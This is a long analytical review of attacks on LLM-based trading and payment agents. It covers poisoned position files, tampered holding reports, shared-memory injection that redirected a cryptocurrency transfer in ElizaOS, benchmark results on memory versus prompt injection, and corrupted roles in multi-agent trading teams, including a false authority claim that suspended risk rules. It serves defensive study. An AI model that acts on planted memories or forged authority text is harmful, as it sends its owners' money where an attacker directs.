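The next day, the tool showed Microsoft at $520.54 and Apple at $258.45. The agent calculated a gain of $3,029, noted that the rebound might not last, and sold everything. Both decisions made sense given the prices it saw.

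On 24 October, the agent reported that it still held the nine Apple shares, and did nothing.

| | After the sales on 23 October | Agent's report on 24 October |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft shares | 0 | 0 |
| Apple shares | 0 | 9, worth $2,336 |
| Cash | $5,668 | $3,353 |
| Total | $5,668 | $5,689 |

The two totals differ by only $21 because the agent's record left out both the Apple sale and the cash from it. Someone who watched only the account's total value would have missed the error, which shows up only when shares and cash are compared separately.

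Yan and colleagues call the phantom holding a hallucination caused by the rapid price changes. But their log's summary of that day's input mentions a portfolio reconciliation that showed some shares remaining. If the agent received that information, it repeated a faulty record rather than misremembering. The two causes need different fixes, and one unrepeated episode is not enough to tell which occurred.

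The profit was also an artifact of the simulation, which filled both orders at the false prices. At the prices before the supposed crash, the same shares would have cost about $4,800, far more than the agent had. A real broker would have rejected the orders or filled them at much higher prices.

Software can easily flag a 60% fall that appears in only one feed, but such checks are rare. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, reviewed 26 agents that trade options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a set price. None checked its market data against another source.

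Newer models usually report an account correctly when software has just shown it to them. *FIDES-Live* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in simulated cryptocurrency accounts and asked each for its cash, holdings and number of completed orders after every round. Across all ten, 90.8% of the reports were correct, and six models, including GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.3, made no errors. Only 14.3% of DeepSeek V3.2's reports were correct. One gave the right cash and holdings but counted two completed orders when there had been none.

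Many of the failures were replies that software could not parse, and 96% of the reports it could parse were correct. The test was also less demanding than trading over several days, because each model received the account's current state immediately before writing its report.

### False trades and false holdings

TradeTrap corrupted the account record in two ways. In one test, which Yan and colleagues call memory poisoning, they added invented trades to the file that carries the agent's positions from one session to the next. The entries recorded sales of existing holdings and purchases of other stocks with the money. They had realistic times, prices and identification numbers, and the agent treated them as its own past actions.

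The adaptive agent's return fell from 7.81% to 1.88%. It kept 59% of its money invested on average, down from 75%, and its volatility also fell. The losses built up gradually, so an alert for sudden drops might have missed them.

It is unclear how much of this loss came from the agent's false beliefs, because Yan and colleagues do not describe a separate, correct account record for this test. If the simulator valued the portfolio from the altered file, the invented trades changed the portfolio itself, and the agent would have lost money on them even without further mistakes. The reported loss would then include both the losses from those trades and the losses from the agent's decisions based on them.

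The test of misreported holdings, called state tampering, is cleaner because Yan and colleagues altered only the number the agent received when it looked up a holding. The simulator still kept a correct record of every trade. The false number differed between the two agents.

The adaptive agent always saw a holding of zero in the target stock, so it kept buying. Its return rose from 7.81% to 9.83% because the market was going up. The largest position grew from 26% of the portfolio to 44% on average, and maximum drawdown rose from 2.3% to 3.1%. As with the bullish campaigns in Wang and Saxena's study of false headlines, the customer earned more by taking a risk that nobody had chosen. With an average of 56% of the portfolio outside its largest position, the agent does not fully fit Yan and colleagues' description of it as, in effect, a buy-and-hold investor in a single stock.

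The procedural agent always saw the same positive holding. It kept selling shares it no longer had, and the account ended the month at $1,929.

### How a constant reading builds a short position

Suppose the agent wants to hold $q^*$ shares. It compares this target with the reported holding $\hat{q}_t$ and orders the difference, so the true holding $q_t$ changes as follows:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + (q^* - \hat{q}_t).$$

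If the report is correct, $\hat{q}_t = q_t$ and the holding reaches the target after one order. If the report is stuck at a constant $h$, the agent places the same order every time, and after $t$ orders

$$q_t = q_0 - t\,(h - q^*).$$

For example, an agent might have an account with $4,000 in cash and ten shares priced at $100 each. It tries to sell all ten, but the account report still shows ten shares after each sale.

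| Sales so far | Reported shares | True shares | Cash | Loss if the price then rises 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | $5,000 | $0 |
| 2 | 10 | −10 | $6,000 | $50 |
| 5 | 10 | −40 | $9,000 | $200 |
| 21 | 10 | −200 | $25,000 | $1,000 |

A negative holding is a short position. The account has sold borrowed shares and must buy them back later, so it loses money when the price rises. After 21 sales, the account has $25,000 in cash and owes shares worth $20,000, so it is still worth $5,000. But a 5% rise in the share price would now reduce that value by a fifth. The cash balance is misleading here because it grows with every mistaken sale.

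If a report is stuck at zero, the agent makes the opposite error and buys $q^*$ shares every time until it runs out of cash. Short sales bring in cash, so nothing in the account itself limits them.

In the TradeTrap run, the procedural agent's positions averaged 6.5 times the value of its account. Its maximum drawdown was 92%, so if the account peaked near $5,000, it fell to about $400. US rules limit initial leverage on stocks to 2:1, as Wang and Saxena note, so a broker that applied the limit would have refused many of the later sales. The 61% loss therefore partly reflects a simulator that let the short position grow. Yan and colleagues conclude that small distortions can cause large losses without triggering conventional safeguards, but the leverage limit is a conventional safeguard, and their most extreme run would have triggered it.

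The same run shows that a Sharpe ratio can be high even when an account collapses. Yan and colleagues report a ratio of 1.98 for it, which would normally indicate an excellent strategy. The ratio uses the average daily return, which can be positive in an account that loses most of its money. For example, an account that falls 90% one day, from $5,000 to $500, and rises 290% the next, to $1,950, has an average daily return of +100% and a total return of −61%.

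A broker's software once made the same kind of mistake with real money, though no language model or attacker was involved. On 1 August 2012, an order router at the US firm Knight Capital kept sending orders for trades it had already completed, because another part of the firm's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled but did not pass this on to the router. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order in the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

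### Do fixed stages protect an agent?

Yan and colleagues see a trade-off between the two designs. In their account, adaptive agents earn more when their information is good but overreact when it is bad. Bad information in the news affects procedural agents less, because a headline can influence only certain stages, but their fixed logic treats a corrupted record as fully reliable.

The inverted instructions give some support to the claim about damping, since the adaptive agent lost 6.9 points and the procedural agent lost 0.3. But the procedural agent had only 21% of its money invested in the clean run, compared with 75% for the adaptive agent, so any mistake affected less money. Dividing each loss by the share invested gives 9.3 for the adaptive agent and 1.6 for the procedural agent, a smaller ratio but still a clear difference. The fake news test gives weaker support because the procedural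 agent's clean result is in doubt.

The evidence that procedural agents are more vulnerable to corrupted records is weak. The 61% loss and the 9.83% gain came from different false readings, one stuck at a positive number and the other at zero. The procedural agent could also sell short. The adaptive agent relied on its false reading just as completely. When both agents received false trade records, the adaptive agent lost 5.9 points and the procedural agent lost 1.2.

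A fair comparison would give both designs the same false readings and the same permission to sell short. An adaptive agent could in principle notice that its reported holding never changes and use another tool to investigate, but the one in this test kept buying. Neither design addresses manipulation that spreads between agents, such as tampering with one member of a team.

### Checking holdings against the broker's record

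The obvious defense is to compare what the agent believes it owns with the broker's record before each order. If $b_i$ is the believed amount of asset $i$, with cash counted as one of the assets, and $q_i$ is the broker's figure, the software sends the order only if

$$|b_i - q_i| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $\epsilon$ allows for rounding. In the worked example, the check would stop the agent after its first sale, when the report shows ten shares and the broker shows none. The short position would never open. A report stuck at zero would fail as soon as the agent owned a share, and the nine phantom Apple shares would fail too, provided that the check covered what the model wrote as well as what the software had stored.

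In TradeTrap, Yan and colleagues recommend verifying an agent's state, but they report no run with such a check. Ren and colleagues found no study that deliberately introduces faults and compares the agent's records with those of a broker or a blockchain.

The EU rules on the *Resilience of Trading Systems* already require firms that use trading algorithms to compare their own logs with the records of their brokers and trading venues, in real time where those parties supply real-time data. *Algorithmic trading* (2017), by the EU's markets regulator ESMA, explains that firms should find discrepancies early and know their true exposure before they breach their own limits.

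The check needs its own connection to the broker. In TradeTrap's test of misreported holdings, the false number came from the interface the agent used to read its positions. A check that used the same interface would receive the same false number and approve the order.

A comparison of the software's records with the broker's also has to allow for orders that are still open. *AllPath*'s software once displayed an order submitted at 16:27 on a Monday as already filled. The order filled at 9:34 the next morning, and the operator misunderstood the position for 17 hours. A simple comparison during that time would have raised an alarm over an ordinary delay. Software can avoid this by recording submitted and filled orders separately and comparing each list with the broker's.

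Comparing orders also catches errors that leave the holdings unchanged. In another incident, the broker's system sent *AllPath* a reply that looked successful but contained no order number. The software recorded the orders as submitted, and five trading rules that could each fire only once were used up on trades that never happened. The operator found the problem by reading the journal. The software now treats a reply without an order number as an error.

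If someone places unauthorized trades at the broker, those trades can appear in both the broker's record and the agent's, so comparing the two records may not reveal them. Software has to check every completed trade against the orders the agent sent.

Tian and colleagues provide some evidence that routine reconciliation would not cause constant false alarms. They rebuilt each account from its previous state and its recorded trades:

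$$q_{\text{after}} = q_{\text{before}} + \text{shares bought} - \text{shares sold}.$$

They did the same for cash, including fees. The results matched the stored accounts in all 7,299 cryptocurrency rounds and all 310 stock rounds. A check based on the models' written reports would have raised an alarm in about 9% of the cryptocurrency rounds, so the believed holdings should come from a software ledger wherever possible. However, these accounts were local simulations without the delays and lost messages of a real broker, and nobody had tampered with them.

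A mismatch also has to stop the order automatically. At Knight, senior staff saw positions building up on a monitoring screen soon after the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but neither the screen nor the limit was connected to the router, which kept trading.

Blocking every order after a mismatch could trap the owner in a losing position. But exempting all closing trades, as *AllPath*'s value caps do, is unsafe if the reported holding is false, because selling shares the account does not own creates a new risk. A safer exception would allow sales only up to the number of shares in the broker's record. This would have prevented the procedural agent's short position even without a full reconciliation, and the owner could still have sold any shares the account did hold.

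These checks would not have stopped the losses from fake news or inverted instructions, because the agent's account records were correct in those runs. They would also miss false records of anything the broker does not track. For example, an agent's stored conversations can contain a false instruction about where to send a payment, which can't be checked against a brokerage statement.

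## False memories in cryptocurrency agents

A false memory of where to send a payment can cost an agent's owner money even if every record of holdings is correct. Nobody can reverse a blockchain transfer, so money sent to the wrong person is usually lost. In 2025, Patlan and colleagues tested such false memories on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency, make payments and post on social media. Agents built with it managed more than $25 million at the time.

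### One history for every user

An ElizaOS agent relies on plugins, separate pieces of software that connect it to platforms such as Discord and X and carry out its transactions. The plugins hold the keys to the agent's wallet and never pass them to the model. This prevents the model from leaking a key, but the model's output still determines when and where the plugins send money.

The version that Patlan and colleagues tested kept its conversations with all users, on all platforms, in one database. For each new request, the software added recent entries from that database to the model's context. The sharing was deliberate because it lets an agent that serves an investment community remind members of earlier decisions and use what it learned from one member to help another. Two other popular systems, Zerebro and Game by Virtuals, used similar memory.

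Because the agent kept one shared history, anyone who could talk to it could also add to the history it used for everyone else. In one test, a message on Discord left false entries in the database, although the agent's visible reply was harmless. When another account on X later asked the agent to send cryptocurrency to one address, the agent sent it to the address in the false entries instead. The transfer ran on a test network, so nobody lost real money. The attacker only needed to send a message, whereas the false position files in *TradeTrap* (2025) required write access to the agent's system.

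The attack changed only the stored history. The user's request and the outside data were genuine, so a filter that checked only new messages would have found nothing wrong when the transfer took place.

### Why the model trusts its history

The model receives its history as text, with no proof of who wrote each entry. If the history shows the agent already accepted a rule or made a similar transfer, the model tends to treat a matching request as normal.

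An agent can treat even a genuine transfer in its history as a precedent for a malicious one. Patlan and colleagues first stopped a simple malicious transfer request on X by marking posts as data and telling the model not to follow instructions in them. But if the owner had recently made a legitimate transfer through another channel, none of the prompt-based defenses they tried on X blocked the malicious request.

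The Discord test is weaker evidence for this explanation because its false entries contained both an instruction and invented examples of the agent obeying it. A test with only the examples would show whether they are enough to mislead the agent.

These demonstrations redirected payments rather than trades. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents in commerce, warns that false memories of past experience could also push an agent toward trades the attacker wants. Patlan and colleagues tested trades in their benchmark, CrAIBench.

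### What CrAIBench measured

CrAIBench gives an agent tasks in simulated cryptocurrency accounts. Most tasks take several steps, such as checking a price and then placing an order that fits the recent trend. An attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted. Software checks this by looking at how the accounts changed. The multi-step tests cover 135 tasks and 564 manipulations in three environments.

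Patlan and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, all from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025. The success rates below are for Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four, averaged over three versions of the system prompt.

| Environment | Tasks | Manipulations | Style of manipulation | Prompt injection | Memory injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic blockchain operations, such as transfers | 25 | 50 | Blunt | 0.0% | 48.7% |
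| Trading | 78 | 390 | Persuasive | 0.4% | 55.6% |
| Community votes and digital collectibles | 32 | 124 | Most manipulative | 4.8% | 56.5% |
| **All** | **135** | **564** | | **1.4%** | **55.1%** |

Sonnet 3.7 resisted almost all prompt injections but followed more than half of the false memories. The other three models also followed false memories more often than prompt injections.

The two attacks differed in both their framing and how they reached the model, which makes them hard to compare directly. The core text was the same, but the prompt injections came inside a conspicuous "important message", while the false memories followed a neutral introduction. Patlan and colleagues chose that wrapper because it had worked best in an earlier benchmark, but a newer model might recognize it. The prompt injections also arrived in data that the agent fetched with its tools, whereas in a sample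 log the retrieved memory appears in a message with the user's role. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) notes that AI companies train models to give content from tools less authority. Some of the gap may therefore come from the route and not from the model's trust in its own past. Testing the same text in both places would settle whether it does.

CrAIBench also places the false memory directly in the context. In a real system, the agent first has to store the entry and later retrieve it:

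$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

The 55.1% figure estimates only the last factor. An agent that stored half of the false entries and always retrieved them would have an overall rate of about 28%.

### Warnings, data markers and confirmation

One version of the system prompt had no special security advice, one warned about harmful instructions in memory and tool results, and one told the agent to ask the user for confirmation before any transaction. The table gives the results for the trading environment.

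| System prompt | Clean tasks completed, four models | Prompt injection | Memory injection | Clean tasks completed, Sonnet 3.7 | Memory injection, Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 84% | 52% | 86% | 95% | 74% |
| Warning | 82% | 22% | 72% | 94% | 57% |
| Ask for confirmation | 29% | 7% | 45% | 78% | 36% |

The warning more than halved the success rate of prompt injection and barely affected performance on ordinary tasks, but false memories still worked 72% of the time. On GPT-4o-mini, the warning lowered the success rate of memory injection only from 95% to 94%.

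Prompting the agent to ask for confirmation further reduced the success of both attacks, but it also stopped most of the legitimate work, probably because the simulation had no user to answer. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini completed only 2 of its 78 clean trading tasks but still carried out the attacker's goal in 54% of memory injections. The false memories may have suggested that the user had already approved the action, and some of the benchmark's manipulations included that claim explicitly. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a user's task often requires several correct steps and an attacker's goal may require only one. But they suggest that a confirmation rule given only in the prompt is unreliable. Patlan and colleagues suggest asking the user through a separate channel, such as a phone notification, so that software can hold the transaction until the user answers.

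The benchmark cannot measure the benefit of data markers because all three prompts used them. It shows only that the markers did not stop memory injection.

Separate detectors for prompt injection also performed poorly. Patlan and colleagues tested three of them with GPT-4o. The best, Meta's PromptGuard 2, missed about half of the false memories when set to flag fewer than 10% of harmless inputs. Another, DataSentinel, raised false alarms on 40% of harmless tasks and barely reduced the attacks. The researchers suspect that these detectors look for commands, whereas a false memory reads like a record of something already done.

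The same group found a similar weakness in web-browsing agents. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) altered the agents' stored plans and succeeded up to three times as often as with comparable prompt attacks. Their success rate was highest, at 94.7%, on tasks that required an opinion. Choosing what to buy is closer to forming an opinion than to looking up a fact, but the study did not test trades.

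### Training a model to resist false memories

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on selected examples, gave the largest reduction. Patlan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added and 3,000 ordinary requests. The examples included short reasoning that led to the correct action.

| Qwen2.5-14B | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks done correctly under attack | Clean tasks completed |
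|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 44.6% | 83.9% |
| Original with defensive prompt | 55.4% | 19.0% | 83.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 1.7% | 85.1% | 87.1% |

Training without the examples of reasoning reduced the attack success rate only to 8.3%, and training on attacks alone, without ordinary requests, lowered the completion rate on clean tasks to about 80%.

The test used 31 tasks that each needed one step, and 121 attacks, so the 1.7% means that two attacks succeeded. In a longer task, the agent may consult the false memory many times. If it had an independent 1.7% chance of following the memory at each of 20 steps, the chance of at least one failure would be

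$$1 - (1 - 0.017)^{20} \approx 29\%.$$

The chances at each step would not be independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. But a low rate on single steps does not guarantee a low rate over a whole task. Longer tasks also depend more on genuine memories, such as the size of the last trade. A model could score well on this test by ignoring its memory, and the reported results do not rule that out.

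The attackers did not adapt their attacks to the fine-tuned model. Motwani cites earlier work in which attackers who could revise their attempts broke defenses that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks. Fine-tuning also leaves the false entry in the database, where another model could read it after an upgrade.

### What ElizaOS changed

The Discord test took place in March 2025. Two months later, draft promotional posts by ElizaOS (2025) still presented memory shared across Discord, Telegram and Slack as a feature of version 2.

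In November 2025, ElizaOS announced database rules that separate memories by user. ElizaOS explained later that month that when the agent handles a request, the database returns only the entries the current user is allowed to see. The model cannot override these rules, because the database enforces them. However, release notes in NewReleases' *github elizaOS/eliza v1.6.5* mention running with database isolation disabled, so an installation may not be protected.

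Separating users should make it much harder for one user's false entry to affect another's payment, although the November announcement reports no test of the Discord attack. Everyone in a chat room can still access its messages and logs, so a false entry in a group chat could reach other members. The rules also don't protect against false information that an agent picks up while working for a single user, such as a new bank account number in a forged email.

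Corgea's *Spring AI* lists a similar high-severity 2026 vulnerability in a general-purpose Java framework that let a user's message enter the agent's memory and change its later behavior. AWS's *Design principles* advise developers to treat everything an agent reads from memory as untrusted and to divide memory along trust boundaries.

### Newer models still act on false memories

*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents in July 2026. With no defense, between 55% and 67% of the false memories moved the agent's answer toward the attacker's target. A filter for unusual memories reduced the overall rate to 43%, and cleaning the stored text reduced it to 27%. At the highest difficulty level, the rate with cleaning was 37%.

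In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process of storing, retrieving and acting on a false memory. Their 155 test runs cover banking, travel and office work and last 3 to 60 sessions. The main model was GPT-5.6 Luna, which Wang also used for trading. Attacks worked on all five memory systems tested, and a program that revised the false text after each failure raised their success by about 2% to 31%. An agent that acted on a false memory could also write new notes based on it, so deleting the original entry would not always remove the error.

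Motwani's November 2026 test is closer to Patlan and colleagues' case because many of its attacks change where a payment goes. A simulated office assistant worked through 60 sessions, paying invoices and sending reports to invented companies. It also read outside documents, 30 of which contained false payment details, false contacts or unwanted standing instructions. Repeating the test with different random seeds gave 150 such items per model. An attack counted as successful if the assistant later used the false detail in an action or carried out the instruction.

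| Model | Attack success, no defense | Source labels shown to the model | Source rules enforced by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Undefended models differed mostly in how many false items they saved. Haiku saved 6%, Sonnet 5.5 saved 53%, and Llama saved all of them. Of all the false items, 43% succeeded against Sonnet 5.5, so it acted on roughly four fifths of those it had saved. It had little chance of telling them from real entries, because the undefended system did not record where entries came from.

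Refusing to store information has a cost too. GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight genuine payment accounts that arrived in outside documents.

### Recording where each memory came from

Patlan and colleagues recommend integrity checks on stored memory, which can mean either digital signatures or provenance records. A signature on each entry shows whether someone changed it after the agent stored it. This would have exposed the false instruction in another of their tests, which they wrote directly into an agent's database to redirect a transfer on a test network. The Discord entries would have passed the check because the agent's own software stored them. Detecting those entries requires a provenance record, which shows who supplied the information.

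Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, explains why software has to record the source when it first stores an entry. An agent that reads a malicious web page may summarize it in its own words. The summary looks harmless, and if the link to the web page is lost, it also looks like the agent's own work. Louck's system therefore gives a derived note the lowest trust level of anything that went into it:

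$$T(\text{note}) = \min_i T(\text{source}_i).$$

In Louck's system, an untrusted memory can inform an answer, but it cannot by itself cause a payment or another important action. The action needs support from two independent trusted sources or the user's approval of that exact action, and the approval no longer counts if the recipient changes. Against attacks that disguised the source, existing defenses failed up to 68% of the time, while Louck's system stopped every attack on eight models.

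Louck also used software to check every reachable state in a small model of the system and found no way to bypass the rule. That result depends on correct source labels. If an attacker takes over a trusted channel, the attacker's false entries receive a trusted label.

Motwani tested both showing such labels to the model and enforcing them in software. When Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku could see that a memory was labelled untrusted, they never used it for a real action, but Llama did in 347 of 349 cases. Visible labels can therefore work well, but changing the model could remove the protection, whereas software rules apply to every model. With software enforcement, 5% of attacks on Llama still succeeded because the simulated user approved one bad request in ten. When the user approved half of the bad requests, the rate rose to 15%.

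### What source rules would cost a trading agent

Louck reports no loss of legitimate work, while Motwani found that enforcement lowered the share of requests completed without involving the user from between 89% and 100% to 86% for every model. The two results are compatible because Louck allows legitimate actions after a confirmation, while Motwani's measure excludes requests that need one. Each genuine fact from outside needed one exchange with the user, after which the system treated it as trusted.

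Labels without enforcement could reduce unaided completion even more, with Gemini completing only 70% of requests unaided. When the software merged a user's answer with an older untrusted note, it gave the result the lower trust level, so cautious models asked the same question again. Storing trusted and untrusted entries separately solved this.

Labels also let Motwani clean up after an attack by deleting everything that came from the malicious documents, which left no false items. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the false items the models had saved remained. Motwani did not measure how many genuine memories the deletion removed.

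Requiring users to confirm outside information would be a much greater burden for an agent that trades on news. A supplier's bank account rarely changes, so one confirmation can cover many payments. But nearly every headline is a new fact from an outside source, and confirming each one would leave the user with about as much work as trading by hand. Strict source rules therefore suit payment addresses, risk limits and standing instructions. Remembered news could keep its source label and be treated like unverified news the agent has just read, influencing only a small position. Barton and colleagues' live trading system also used short memories with source labels.

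A list of approved addresses, enforced outside the model, would have stopped the redirected transfers regardless of what the agent remembered. Patlan and colleagues object that such a list is inconvenient for people who often pay new addresses, but that matters less for an agent that only trades, since it rarely needs to pay new ones. The list would not prevent a false memory from causing a bad trade within the account, so the operator would also need to limit which tokens the agent can buy, how much it can spend and how much it can borrow.

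## Teams of agents and where a false signal is stopped

Many trading systems divide each decision among several LLM agents. If a false headline or a corrupted prompt misleads one of them, the others may still stop the trade.

*TradingAgents* (2024) introduced a widely used design modelled on a trading firm. Analysts report on prices, news, social media and company finances, and two researchers debate whether to buy. Traders with different appetites for risk then propose an order, and a risk team reviews it. The software had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub by October 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*.

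Na and colleagues built a version of this team in which the risk manager makes the final decision, and corrupted one role at a time. The team made one decision per day on each of five assets (Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Bitcoin) for 61 trading days in early 2026, or 305 decisions per run. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini for the analysts.

### Success by role

The rates below are the share of eligible decisions that moved to the attacker's target. A decision is eligible if the clean team would have chosen something else.

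| What the attacker altered | Role affected | Pushed to sell | Pushed to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the news articles | News analyst | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| A tenth of the social media posts, by adding instructions | Social media analyst | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| One debater's prompt | Researcher | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| The trader's objective | Trader | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| The risk manager's input, by adding a false claim of authority | Risk manager | 95.5% | 98.9% |

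The first two attacks need only the ability to publish online, while the other three need access to the system. The attack in the last row combined inside access, text that claimed to suspend the risk rules, and an agent that nobody checked afterwards, so Na and colleagues don't conclude from it that risk managers are easy to fool.

An operator can remove that last weakness by separating the two jobs. If the risk manager could only reject or shrink the trader's orders, an attacker who controlled it could let bad trades through or block good ones, but could not start a purchase. Hard limits would still apply to any order it approved.

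The attack on the trader was much less effective, although the trader acts just before the risk manager. An intact risk manager may have rejected the altered proposals, but Na and colleagues did not test this. The attack also differed in telling the trader to do the opposite of what the evidence suggested. Holding has no opposite, so Na and colleagues excluded days when the clean team held, which left 122 eligible decisions for selling and 80 for buying.

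When the share of fake articles rose from 10% to 40%, the attacker's success rate in pushing the team to buy rose from 19.1% to 28.4%. Doubling the share to 80% raised the rate to only 30.6%. The other analysts still had genuine information, which probably limited the damage.

The effect differed widely between assets, which the averages don't show. At the 10% setting, false news made the team buy Tesla on 4.9% of eligible days and Microsoft on 54.5%, though Microsoft had only 22 eligible days. The clean team never bought Tesla during the quarter but bought Microsoft on 39 of 61 days, so the false news about Microsoft encouraged a trade the team already favored.

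Some of the lower rates may also include decisions that would have changed between runs without an attack. Na and colleagues repeated the attacked runs three times on 50 of the 305 decisions and found that the rates differed by 4.2 percentage points on average. They don't report repeating the clean runs. This instability can't plausibly explain a rate of 95%, but it could account for part of a rate near 20%.

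### Four ways to connect three analysts

In a second set of tests, Na and colleagues simplified the team to three analysts, who covered market data, social media and news. They connected the analysts in four ways and gave each design a score for how much of a false signal should survive:

$$\text{APS} = \frac{1-p}{1+k}.$$

APS stands for Adversarial Signal Preservation Score, $k$ is the number of extra stages that combine or revise the reports before the decision, and $p$ is 1 if the team votes and 0 otherwise.

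| Design | How the team decides | $k$ | $p$ | APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | One decision agent reads all three reports | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hybrid | Analysts revise their reports after reading the others', then the system combines them | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Voting | The majority of the three analysts wins | Any | 1 | 0 |

The score depends on two assumptions. The first is that each extra stage dilutes a false report, which is wrong if a later agent trusts the report and repeats it more confidently. The second is that a vote discards a single false opinion, which is true only if the two honest analysts agree on a different opinion. Na and colleagues devised the score after seeing their results, so its fit to those results does not show that it can predict new ones.

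The table gives the success rates for GPT-4.1. The attacks on news and social media changed a tenth of what one analyst read. The attack on the market analyst gave that agent a different objective by changing its prompt.

| Target and attacked analyst | Voting | Hybrid | Linear | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell: news | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Sell: social media | 1.6% | 4.1% | 10.5% | 21.0% |
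| Sell: market data | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.0% | 55.7% |
| Buy: news | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| Buy: social media | 51.2% | 28.1% | 44.8% | 33.2% |
| Buy: market data | 9.5% | 45.1% | 57.8% | 61.6% |

The score ranks the designs correctly in four of these six rows. In the other two, voting was the weakest design instead of the strongest.

With Qwen3, none of the six rows followed the expected order. False news meant to prompt selling succeeded most often against the hybrid team, at 29.0%, compared with 16.7% against the central one. Analysts who read each other's reports may have spread the false story instead of diluting it. Attacks meant to prompt buying succeeded in 40% to 94% of cases, but each rate is based on only 45 to 106 decisions.

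Na and colleagues report that the score correlates strongly with average success across the four designs, at 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.88 for Qwen3. With only four points, unrelated numbers would have a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 12% to 15% of the time. Across the 240 individual combinations of model, design, attack, target and asset, the rank correlation was 0.18.

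The Qwen3 results also show a weakness in the targeted success rate, which leaves out the days when the team bought in the clean run. When the attacker altered the market analyst's prompt to make the hybrid team buy, the attack succeeded on 40% of eligible days, or about 19 decisions. Yet the team bought less often overall than in the clean run, where it bought on 251 days, so the attack must have cancelled more purchases than it added.

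### When one corrupted vote is enough

Suppose the news analyst has read false good news and votes to buy. Whether the team buys then depends on the two honest analysts.

| Honest votes | Corrupted vote | Team's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hold, hold | Buy | Hold |
| Buy, hold | Buy | Buy |
| Buy, sell | Buy | Buy |

In the second row, the team would have held if the news analyst had voted to hold, so the attacker needed only one honest analyst who already leaned toward buying.

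On GPT-4.1, at least one honest analyst voted to buy on 44.6% of eligible days, nearly the same as the 44.2% success rate of false news against the voting team. Attacks aimed at selling rarely worked, probably because the honest analysts almost never voted to sell. Without an attack, the voting team sold only once in 305 decisions.

Even a weak lean among honest analysts can give an attacker many chances. If each of the two has an independent chance $b$ of voting to buy, the chance that at least one does is

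$$1-(1-b)^2.$$

With $b = 0.25$, this is 44%. A panel of five with one corrupted member would buy only if at least two of its four honest analysts voted to buy, which would happen 26% of the time. In practice, honest analysts who use the same model or read the same feed will often vote the same way, so a larger panel may help less than this.

When the attacker corrupted both the news and the social media analyst, success rose to 68.7%. Two votes make a majority, so on the days the attack failed, at least one of the two must not have voted to buy. Altering the prompts of two analysts raised success only from 9.5% to 12.9%, because the altered prompts rarely made both vote to buy.

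An operator could require all three votes before buying, so that one corrupted analyst could not complete a purchase alone. But the clean GPT-4.1 voting team already held on 293 of 305 days, and a stricter rule would make it trade even less.

Attacks meant to induce buying succeeded less often against all four team designs than against a single agent. On GPT-4.1, they succeeded 70.2% of the time against the single agent and 29.1% to 48.1% of the time against the teams. On Qwen3, the rates were 87.9% for the single agent and 60.1% to 82.2% for the teams. The comparison favors the teams because it includes the attack that alters a prompt, which corrupts only one of three analysts in a team but corrupts the sole decision-maker in the single-agent setup.

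### Flipped decisions and lost money

Na and colleagues also measured how much a successful attack cost. They gave each simulated account $100,000 and replayed the clean decisions. For each successful attack, they then changed that one day's decision and ran the replay again. The effect of changing day $i$ is

$$m_i = V_i^{\text{flip}} - V^{\text{clean}},$$

where each $V$ is the account's value at the end of the quarter. The table covers the attacks on the full team and averages the runs aimed at buying and selling.

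| Attack | Decisions flipped | Average effect per attempt | Median effect per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's prompt | 47.6% | −$60 | $0 |
| Risk manager's input | 97.2% | −$43 | $0 |
| Instructions in social posts | 26.9% | −$30 | $0 |
| False news | 20.5% | +$4 | $0 |
| Trader's objective | 15.9% | +$40 | −$85 |

The median is $0 because a decision to buy invests all the account's cash and a decision to sell closes the whole position. If the account has owned the stock since Monday and an attack changes Wednesday's decision from hold to buy, there is no cash left to spend. An attack that changes the decision to sell likewise does nothing if the account is already in cash, but both changes count as successful attacks.

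An account that bought in smaller steps would still have cash to invest, so it could lose money in the first case. The result therefore does not show that a compromised risk manager is harmless. The averages, which range from a loss of 0.06% of the account to a gain of 0.04%, are also too small to rank the attacks by the losses they cause. The gain from altering the trader's objective came from a few unusually profitable days.

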